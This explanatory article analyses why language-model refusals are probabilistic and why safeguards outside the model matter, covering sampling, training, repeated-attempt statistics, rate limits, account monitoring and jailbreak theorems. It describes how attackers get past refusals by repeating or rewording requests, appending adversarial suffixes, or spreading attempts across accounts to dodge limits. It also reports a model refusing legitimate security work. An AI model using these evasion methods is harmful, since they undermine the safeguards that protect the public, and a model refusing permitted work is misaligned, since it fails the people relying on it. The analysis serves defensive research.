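# Probabilistic refusals and the case for safeguards outside the model

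## What does it mean that a refusal is probabilistic?

Companies train large language models, which are programs that write text, to decline certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into someone else's computer. This learned tendency, called trained refusal, is probabilistic, so there is always some chance that the model will comply. Most developers therefore add protections in the software around the model. How much those protections matter depends on where the uncertainty in a refusal comes from.

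*Project Glasswing*, a post published on 18 May 2026 by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes inconsistent refusals by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Cloudflare's engineers had used the model to look for security flaws in more than fifty of their own code repositories. On one project, the model at first refused, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, though the code was the same. In another codebase, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, a small program that proves a bug is usable. Framing the same request differently changed the answer, and even an identical request could get different answers on different runs. Cloudflare concluded that the refusals were real but not consistent enough to serve as "a complete safety boundary on their own".

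The version Cloudflare tested lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models, so the refusals came from the model itself. The refused requests were also legitimate work, so the inconsistency slowed defenders somewhat without helping attackers. Cloudflare reported examples but no counts. A model that refuses a given request seven times in ten will refuse and then agree in about one pair of attempts in five (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), even if the environment stays the same. No one can tell from a single pair whether the change of environment mattered or the model would have agreed on a second try anyway.

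### How a model picks its words

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break the writing of an answer into small steps. The model takes in its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever it has already written of its answer. It then computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, a token being a word or a piece of one. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities p:

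pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A program called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

Suppose a model should decline a request, and treat each possible opening of its answer as a single token. In this invented example, at temperature 1, the answer starts with "I can't" with probability 0.80, "Sorry" with 0.15, "Sure" with 0.04 and "Here" with 0.01. The decoder chooses an opening using a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.95 give a refusal, so on average one attempt in twenty starts by complying. A draw of 0.97, for example, gives "Sure". Because "Sure" is now part of the context, the most likely next words are those that usually follow it.

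The generator is an ordinary algorithm whose whole sequence of numbers is determined by a starting value, the seed. The same seed, context, model and computing conditions give the same answer. But fixing the seed does not make a good answer more likely. If the seed yields 0.97 at this step, the model complies on every rerun.

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores. In this example, the chance of a complying start falls from 5% to about 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 19% at 2. The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so the decoder normally takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. The answer then always begins "I can't". Softmax never gives a token with a finite score a probability of exactly zero, because exponentials are always positive. Some decoders discard all but the k most likely tokens, but they choose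 by rank, regardless of what the tokens mean.

Treating the opening word as the whole decision is a simplification, but it has some basis. *ShallowDefend* (2026) cites research finding that safety training changes a model's probabilities almost exclusively over the first few tokens of an answer. The decision can come later in models that write out an assessment before they answer. In the system that *ShallowDefend* proposes, the effect of training peaks near the token that gives the verdict, though the decoder still picks that token in the same way.

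### How training produces a refusal

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) minimises −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), averaged over the examples, where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token yₜ of the example answer, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. When the example answer to a toxic prompt is a refusal, minimising this sum raises the probability of "I can't" and, since the probabilities must add to one, lowers the probability of "Sure". The paper cites a 2023 result that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Once the model fits the training examples well, the objective does not specifically target the other 5% of prompts.

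Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader scores safety and another helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal is safe but gets a low reward, and a refusal with useful alternatives gets a higher one. Before this stage, the developers show a model the written safety policy and record its reasoning and answer. They then train on both with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.

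Safety training itself targets a probability. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) makes this explicit by writing safety training as a set of constraints that require the probability of refusal to be high on each unsafe prompt and low on each safe one. These constraints apply to the training prompts. In early experiments with a smaller dataset they did not generalise, and the researchers moved to a collection of 330,000 annotated examples.

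Refusal is a computation that the network learns, not a rule that a developer writes to stop the model when a request is dangerous, and its form depends on the training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method, not just the data, changed how the network arrives at a refusal. Any part of the context can in principle affect the computation, including file names or error messages that a human reader would ignore. This may be why an unrelated change mattered at Cloudflare, if it did.

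### Chance, wording and search

Calling refusals probabilistic can mean that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request, repeated word for word. The 5% in the example is a failure probability in this sense, the chance that one attempt with one exact context gets an answer. It comes from random sampling during decoding, and researchers can measure it by repeating the request, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) did for several small models.

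Calling a refusal probabilistic can also mean that the outcome depends on phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 two prompts that asked for the same electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 supplied the figures when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the prompt opened by asking how to light the material. In its written reasoning, o3 classed the second request as weapons instructions, so the wording, more than luck, seems to account for the difference. To someone observing many users who phrase the same question differently, the refusals will look random even if the model responds to each phrasing the same way every time.

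Different patterns of refusal can produce the same published percentage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.) The rate would be 91.5% if every prompt in the set had an 8.5% chance of getting through, but also if 8.5% of the prompts got through every time. In the first case, an attacker can repeat any prompt until it works. In the second, the attacker has to find a prompt that works, and can then reuse it at will.

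Someone searching for a weakness reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt, rather than picking prompts at random from a test set. The chance of success then depends on the searcher's skill, patience and budget, and on weaknesses the developer has not found. "Probability" here expresses the defender's ignorance more than any frequency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that comes closer to this situation than a fixed list of prompts. An automated attacker gets n attempts and adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. The result still describes only the attackers tested. Discussing a separate set of tests, on whether the model stays within its instructions, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the same holds for jailbreaks.

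### What greedy decoding cures

It is tempting to conclude that a model with the randomness switched off would be safe. Suppose the user in the earlier example presents the request as homework, and the probabilities shift to 0.40 for "I can't", 0.05 for "Sorry", 0.45 for "Sure" and 0.10 for "Here". The softmax formula then gives these chances of a complying start:

| Invented example | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
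|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 19% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Homework wording | 54% | 55% | 57% | 100% |

Greedy decoding removes the one-in-twenty failure on the original wording, but it also turns a slightly more than even chance of failure on the homework wording into a certainty. Because the output is now deterministic, anyone who finds that wording can pass it on, confident that it will work. But a failure that recurs every time is also easier to reproduce and repair. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for diagnosis largely for this reason, while warning against treating them as evidence of how a deployed system will behave.

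Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Computers round arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, that last digit can decide which one scores higher. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B, under greedy decoding, produced a different 58th token when a prompt ran in a batch of eight than when it ran alone, though batches of 32 and 128 made no difference. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), calls varying server load the primary reason nearly all commercial models give varying output at temperature zero. Near-ties are rare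 in clear cases, so this should affect borderline requests most.

Customers often have no access to the settings. Microsoft offers a seed parameter but tells users that determinism is not guaranteed. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends.

### The layer around the model

Cloudflare concluded from its tests that any future model with strong cyber abilities needs additional safeguards before general release. Most of these belong to the deployment layer, which is everything around the model that handles its inputs, outputs, users, data and tools. The best-known part is filters, or classifiers, which are smaller models that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as ways to monitor a model after launch. OpenAI's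 *Our commitment to community safety* adds blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Account rules determine who may use what. For example, OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

Other parts of the layer limit what the model can reach. They determine which documents enter its context. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, such as by sending mail or running code, they also determine which tools it may use and with what permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists many such controls, including approved network destinations, transaction limits, isolated environments for running code, and human approval before an irreversible step.

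### Statistical and structural safeguards

A classifier that sits outside the model is still a statistical safeguard. It learned from examples and misjudges some inputs, so it works only with some probability. A transaction limit, also outside the model, is a structural safeguard, which makes an outcome impossible as long as stated assumptions about the system hold. For example, if the payment software rejects every transfer above 500 dollars and the agent has no other way to move money, no prompt can get a 600-dollar transfer through.

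The technical literature often calls these two kinds of protection probabilistic and deterministic. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), for example, classes carefully worded instructions and attack detectors as probabilistic defences against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It uses "deterministic" only for designs that keep such untrusted material from influencing the agent's decisions. The word "probabilistic" can mislead, since a classifier with a fixed threshold may return the same verdict on the same text every time and still be wrong about some texts.

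*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that placing a safeguard outside the model guarantees little. It considers a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, to preserve ordinary use, and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. If a safe prompt is gradually altered until it becomes dangerous, the wrapper changes nothing up to the edge of the safe region and, by continuity, leaves the prompt on the edge unchanged too. That prompt produces an answer exactly at the threshold of harm. Under stronger assumptions, a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets past the wrapper. Real prompts are strings of symbols with no smooth paths between them, but the paper proves parallel results for that case. It leaves open defences that give up some usefulness or change the architecture.

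Structural protection can also apply inside the model. A network cannot recite a private record that appeared nowhere in its training data or context, so leaving the record out of both prevents a leak, whereas training the model not to reveal it only makes a leak less likely. This protection depends on removing every copy, and developers often find copies with automated detectors of personal information, which are themselves statistical. Differential privacy, a training method that puts a proven mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the finished model, falls between structural and probabilistic protection. It limits leaks without ruling them out, and the *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* notes that differential privacy can make large models less useful.

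The same survey recommends deterministic controls "wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model". A limit such as "no transfer above 500 dollars" is easy to express as a rule. It is harder to write a rule that refuses a chemistry lesson only to someone who means to misuse it, because two people can send the same words with different purposes, so a developer has to rely on judgement by a model, a classifier or a person. Rules can also have gaps. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests defences that take security decisions away from the model, and deliberately varies how complete the rules are and how carefully the software checks the details of each action. If a payment limit covers one tool but overlooks another, an attacker can get past it through the overlooked tool every time, without needing repeated attempts or clever wording.

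## What happens when a refused request is repeated?

Someone who gets a refusal can open a new conversation and send the same request again. If the model's decision depends partly on chance, each new attempt is another chance to get an answer, and enough attempts may eventually produce one. The number needed depends on p, the probability that the model fails to refuse on a single attempt.

The model refuses one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, it refuses n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The only alternative to n refusals is at least one failure, so

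P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always ends in a refusal. The chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. The first failure takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 1,000 here. When n × p is small, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is close to n × p, so doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the risk.

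The formula assumes that each attempt is independently random. Under greedy decoding, a repeated request mostly gets the same answer again. Attempts within one conversation are not independent either, because the earlier refusals become part of the context. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers as independent trials but cautions that shared conditions on a server can correlate them. The probability p also has to be large enough to matter, since a chance of one in a trillion is effectively zero for anyone with a finite budget.

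### Twenty answers to each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, most recently revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen measured how many harmful requests fall between certain refusal and certain compliance. He tested four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 requests under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures, with five random seeds at each), which gave 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once across the 20 settings on 18.4% of requests for Gemma, the steadiest model, and on 27.7% for Qwen 3.

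Part of that variation comes from mixing temperatures. With the temperature fixed and only the seed changing, the share of requests with a changed label was as follows:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

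Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial help, so a changed label does not always mean that a refusal turned into dangerous help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests whose label changed, averaged over all 20 settings, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The consistency of the answers depended heavily on the subject of the request. For 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The figure was 22% for 118 hacking requests and zero for 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that decisions vary where it is unclear what counts as harmful, and a request for a copyrighted passage is a good example. The breakdown is exploratory because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and 292 of them matched no category. Still, the headline figure of 18 to 28% is not the share of weapons or hacking requests that might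 be answered on a second try.

The judge also makes mistakes. For nine requests to Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, all five answers were identical, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them different labels. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Most answers were plain refusals, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed less about which answers gave full help, the ones that matter most. At least one judge saw full help in 3,453 answers, but both did in only 1,417. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with a change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation this removed may be real, because judges are most likely to disagree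 about borderline answers.

Larsen also estimates how many tries a persistent user would need to get full help. The median expected number was two, but this covers only the weakest spots, the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model that gave full help at least once in 20 answers. The other 87% never gave full help, though 20 answers are too few to reveal a small p. A request with a failure probability of 0.1% will be refused all 20 times about 98% of the time.

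Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently, but there is some evidence that they vary too. Broadwater repeated 90 risky prompts on four models, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and all four failed some of the time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked commercial models to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, a request that is objectionable but not dangerous. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in the next, and its behaviour varied even at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times through its website but never through the programming interface. Together with Cloudflare's experience of Claude Mythos Preview, these results make it unlikely that only small models are inconsistent. They do not establish how often current large models comply with seriously dangerous requests.

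### A hundred answers, scored four ways

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested repetition more directly. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, old model and the only one they tested this way. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In the paper's main comparison, where Llama 2 answered each unchanged request once, none of the three automated scoring methods counted any successes.

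After 100 answers per request, the result depended heavily on who or what did the scoring:

| Scoring method | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring for refusal, detail and credibility | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The keyword method checks each answer for listed refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counts any answer without one as a success, whether or not it is useful. When the researchers read examples, they found incoherent text containing words from the request. Such text counts as a success because it has no refusal phrase. A refusal worded in a way the list doesn't cover would also count as a success.

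Repetition makes scoring errors matter much more, because a request counts as a success if even one of its 100 answers passes. If the keyword list wrongly passes 5% of useless answers, the same formula used for the model's failures gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of at least one false success in 100 useless answers. A scorer that is fairly accurate on single answers can therefore count nearly every request as a success, even if the model never gave any useful help.

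The manual figure is the most believable of the four, but it is rough because it rests on one researcher's judgment of what counts as success, for 50 requests and one model. The researcher largely agreed with the Qwen3 evaluator on the requests it had passed, which lends both some support. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many of the extra successes are real and how many are by-products of sampling so many answers. Even so, the rise from no successes in single answers to roughly two requests in five is large, given that the test changed only the number of attempts.

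Like GPT-6 Astra's score on the jailbreak tests, the 42% fits very different patterns of refusal. It would result from a p of about 0.54% on every request, or from a p of 5% on 21 requests and zero on the other 29.

### Why the average misleads

There is good evidence that real failure rates are very unequal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with no jailbreak. They first took one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1:

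| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored these answers, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 answers per request it would mark 63% of requests as failures, even for a model that never failed. Its error rate on plain refusals must be far lower, because more than four-fifths of the requests to Olmo-3-7B produced 10,000 answers without a flag. The judge may make more mistakes on models that produce odder text, so the high figures in the table are less reliable than the low ones.

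The number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising steadily as Angell and colleagues drew more samples, whereas if all requests shared one failure probability, most would first get a harmful answer within a fairly narrow range of attempts. For two requests that they print in full, their estimates of this probability on Phi-4 differ by a factor of almost 200,000. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at low sample counts but worse beyond about 1,000 samples per request, so someone relying on a short test could choose the wrong model for a setting where people will keep trying.

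When some requests succeed more often than others, using the average failure probability can overstate how many will eventually succeed. Imagine 100 harmful requests, of which 90 never succeed and 10 succeed 1% of the time. The mean is (90 × 0 + 10 × 1%) / 100 = 0.1%, the value in the first worked example. Putting that mean into the formula suggests that 63% of the requests will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts at each. The true figure is about 10%, because only ten of the requests can succeed, and all ten almost certainly will have. The table below adds an intermediate case, with failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2%.

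| Expected share of requests with at least one success | 1 attempt each | 100 each | 1,000 each | 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.2% | 0.1% | 9% | 57% | 90% |
| Ten at 1%, ninety at 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

Testing each request once cannot distinguish these three models. The formula that uses the mean always gives the highest possible answer, because the correct calculation averages (1 − p)ⁿ over the requests, and a few requests with p near zero keep that average up however large n becomes.

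In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how slow the rise can be. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed to get help shrinks exponentially with n. Averaged over many requests, it can shrink much more slowly, in proportion to n⁻ᵇ for some constant b. They prove that this happens when the density of p across requests is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. If the probabilities are spread evenly, b = 1, so in the middle row of the table, once n is large, doubling the number of attempts only halves the share of requests for which every attempt has failed.

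This pattern appears in data from jailbreak attempts on versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, using 159 harmful prompts. Those attempts varied the prompts instead of repeating them exactly, but the arithmetic is the same. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Every prompt worked on it within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no highly resistant prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate.

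### One attacker and a million users

The average over a test set hardly matters to a persistent attacker, who wants an answer to a particular question and needs it only once, since a saved answer can be reread and shared. In the example of ten weak requests and ninety firm ones, someone who wants one of the ten has a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts and 99% after 459, while someone who wants one of the ninety will never succeed by repeating the same words. The attacker also has to recognise a good answer among the bad ones. A garbled reply that a keyword list wrongly counts as a success is useless to a person, and someone without expertise may not be able to tell sound instructions from plausible nonsense.

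People who repeat a refused request usually reword it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at trickery. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to about one in five under the worst of the 25 wordings. Because p can change with the wording, the formula for a single wording will understate the danger from an attacker who rephrases.

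A company with millions of ordinary users, most of whom ask a question once, must instead consider the total number of bad answers. Broadwater estimates this as Q × p, where Q is the number of queries and p is the average failure probability. Angell and colleagues point out that with a million queries a day and a p of one in a million, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average. The average failure probability gives the correct expected total even when some requests fail more often than others. A thousand attempts at each of 100 requests will produce about 100 failures whether every request fails 0.1% of the time or ten of them fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. Correlation between attempts does not change the expected total either, but it makes the daily total vary more.

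The mean failure rate is hard to estimate because it has to reflect what people actually ask. Broadwater's 90 prompts all came from a collection of risky requests, so multiplying the failure rate on them by a company's entire traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of incidents. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. At temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers to these prompts. Counting gibberish as a safety failure would add 6,100 incidents for every 100,000 such queries.

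Better training reduces bad answers in ordinary use and slows attackers who repeat a request. If a developer cuts p from 1% to 0.01%, ordinary users receive a hundredth as many bad answers, and an attacker needs an average of 10,000 attempts instead of 100. Whether that stops an attacker depends on how much time and money 10,000 attempts take, and a short program can send them without supervision. Someone therefore has to count the attempts, because their number matters as much as the model's reliability.

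### Who can count the attempts

The model keeps no record of requests it refused in earlier conversations. It computes each answer from its parameters, which stay fixed during use, and from the text in its context. A new conversation contains nothing from previous ones, so the thousandth attempt gives the model the same input as the first. Some products do copy notes from past chats into the context, but the surrounding software stores those notes, not the model.

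The service that runs the model knows which account sent each request and when. Its simplest tool is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. If the cap allows N attempts, the account's chance of success in that period is at most N × p. With p = 0.1% and 20 attempts, the chance is at most 2%. The cap is a structural safeguard on the number of attempts, because rewording a request doesn't give the account an extra attempt. The protection against a harmful answer remains statistical, because even the first attempt may succeed.

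A general rate limit has to be generous because a legitimate business may send thousands of requests an hour, so providers also count suspicious requests separately. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for models with strong cyber abilities, which imposes temporary limits once suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that this system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A person who rephrases a reasonable question five times after a mistaken refusal can look much like an attacker.

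These counts work only if the service knows who is asking. With a limit of 20 attempts per account and p = 0.1%, someone with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts and is back to a 63% chance of success. The problem is harder when a company builds its own product on OpenAI's models, because all its customers reach OpenAI through one account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a stable identifier to each customer's requests, so that it can block one person instead of the whole company. The companies are responsible for stopping blocked customers from signing up again. OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so it cannot reverse a mistaken block.

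Detecting repetition also requires a record of earlier requests, which conflicts with privacy. Many business customers have had agreements under which the provider keeps none of their prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule, in force since 9 June 2026, that the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason it gives is that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", such as hundreds of near-copies of one prompt. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for customers with no-retention agreements judge each interaction separately. A provider can still count flags without keeping any text, and OpenAI applies its cyber thresholds to these customers. But counting flags misses a series of requests that each look harmless.

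Both companies have been trying to solve this problem. OpenAI previewed a system in August 2026 that searches for patterns across interactions but shows the company's staff only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them, and the alerts go to the customer. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that classifiers still check these customers' traffic in real time, but without stored records the classifiers have less to compare a new request with.

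Human reviewers back up the automated counts. At OpenAI, trained staff look at flagged accounts in context, including behaviour over time, and can ban a user's other accounts along with the flagged one. Users can appeal. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many people were repeating refused requests or how many came back under another name.

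None of these measures applies to models that people download and run themselves. Most of the measurements above were made on Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Olmo, which are all available in that form. Users of these downloaded models choose the temperature, no company sees their requests, and the only limit on repetition is the time and electricity they are willing to spend.

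## Can training make refusal certain?

If training could bring the failure probability p to exactly zero, the number of attempts would not matter, because none would succeed. Certain refusal is easy to achieve with a program that replies "I can't help with that" to every message. It is harder to refuse every harmful request while still answering the others, and the usual training methods do not guarantee this.

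### Why training stops short of zero

Suppose again that the first token of an answer decides whether the model refuses, and count all refusing openings as one token. If p is the probability that the model fails to refuse, the supervised fine-tuning loss on a harmful example is −log(1 − p), which reaches zero only when p does. The derivative of the loss with respect to the refusal token's score is −p, so the push towards refusal equals p and shrinks as training succeeds. It is 0.1 when p is 10% and a millionth when p is one in a million. Each further tenfold cut in p also needs a gap between the scores about 2.3 points wider, and no finite gap brings p to zero.

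The developer minimises the average loss over many examples, which can hide a high loss on one of them. With 10,000 harmful training prompts, a model that complies 0.05% of the time on every prompt has an average loss of 0.0005. Another model practically never complies with 9,999 of them but complies 99% of the time with the last. Its average loss is 4.6 / 10,000, or 0.00046, which is slightly better.

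Reinforcement learning has a different limitation, because the grader can only penalise answers that the model writes. If p is 0.01% on some prompt and the model writes 16 answers to it during training, the chance that at least one is a failure is about 0.16%, so there is usually no bad answer to penalise.

The examples also cover very little of what people can type. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, and even a large safety dataset holds only a few hundred thousand prompts. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but attackers use gibberish too. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an automated attack that appends about 20 seemingly random tokens to a harmful request and succeeded up to 84% of the time on models including GPT-3.5. Developers can add such prompts to the training set,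 and the model will then usually refuse similar ones. They have to test how similar a prompt must be, because the training objective puts no limit on p for prompts outside the set.

### A theorem about what remains

These are reasons why training might leave gaps. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) went further in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* and proved that, under certain conditions, some prompt will bring the unwanted behaviour back.

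They write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed anything, and safety training makes it small. Once the context contains some text s, the balance between the components changes according to Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

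Text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the ratio, so the odds grow by a factor of roughly e^β or more per sentence. With α at one in a million and β = 5, the odds are about 0.02 after two sentences, 3 after three and 485 after four, so the model goes from almost always behaving well to almost always behaving badly within a couple of sentences.

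The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the bad component's expected score is at most γ, a negative number, then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

sentences. With the values above and ε = 0.1, that is four sentences. If better training made the bad component a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, the guaranteed length would rise only to seven, because α enters through its logarithm. Under some further assumptions, placing a text in front of the conversation that tells the model to behave well raises the bound in proportion to that text's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log n / β, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers.

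Any distribution can be split into two components, but the theorem by Wolf and colleagues makes two much stronger assumptions: the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt, and the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues describe the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, which is broader than what the theorem establishes. For example, a model that lapses at random in one answer out of a million, whatever came before, has a failure probability above zero. The theorem does not apply to it, because it has no persistently bad component for a prompt to bring forward. The small probability that softmax leaves on every token is therefore not enough to prove that a jailbreak exists.

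The proof also doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find. It builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The copy's sentences turned the original model's expected behaviour negative after roughly three sentences, close to the predicted length, and a protective opening text delayed this by about one sentence. So the construction can work in practice, at least for someone who can fine-tune the target. However, the behaviours they tested were attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, which are very different from giving correct instructions for a weapon. The score also covers only the next sentence.

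The estimated β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit with the right text. The 2023 proof still holds, but the constants come from small models of that time and are weak evidence about current ones.

### What a certified defence certifies

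In the same year, Kumar and colleagues looked for a guarantee in the defender's favour. Their method, erase-and-check, adds a filter in front of the model. The procedure removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum d, and runs the filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure blocks the prompt.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and the procedure blocks the disguised prompt too. This holds for any suffix of at most d tokens, however the attacker searches for it.

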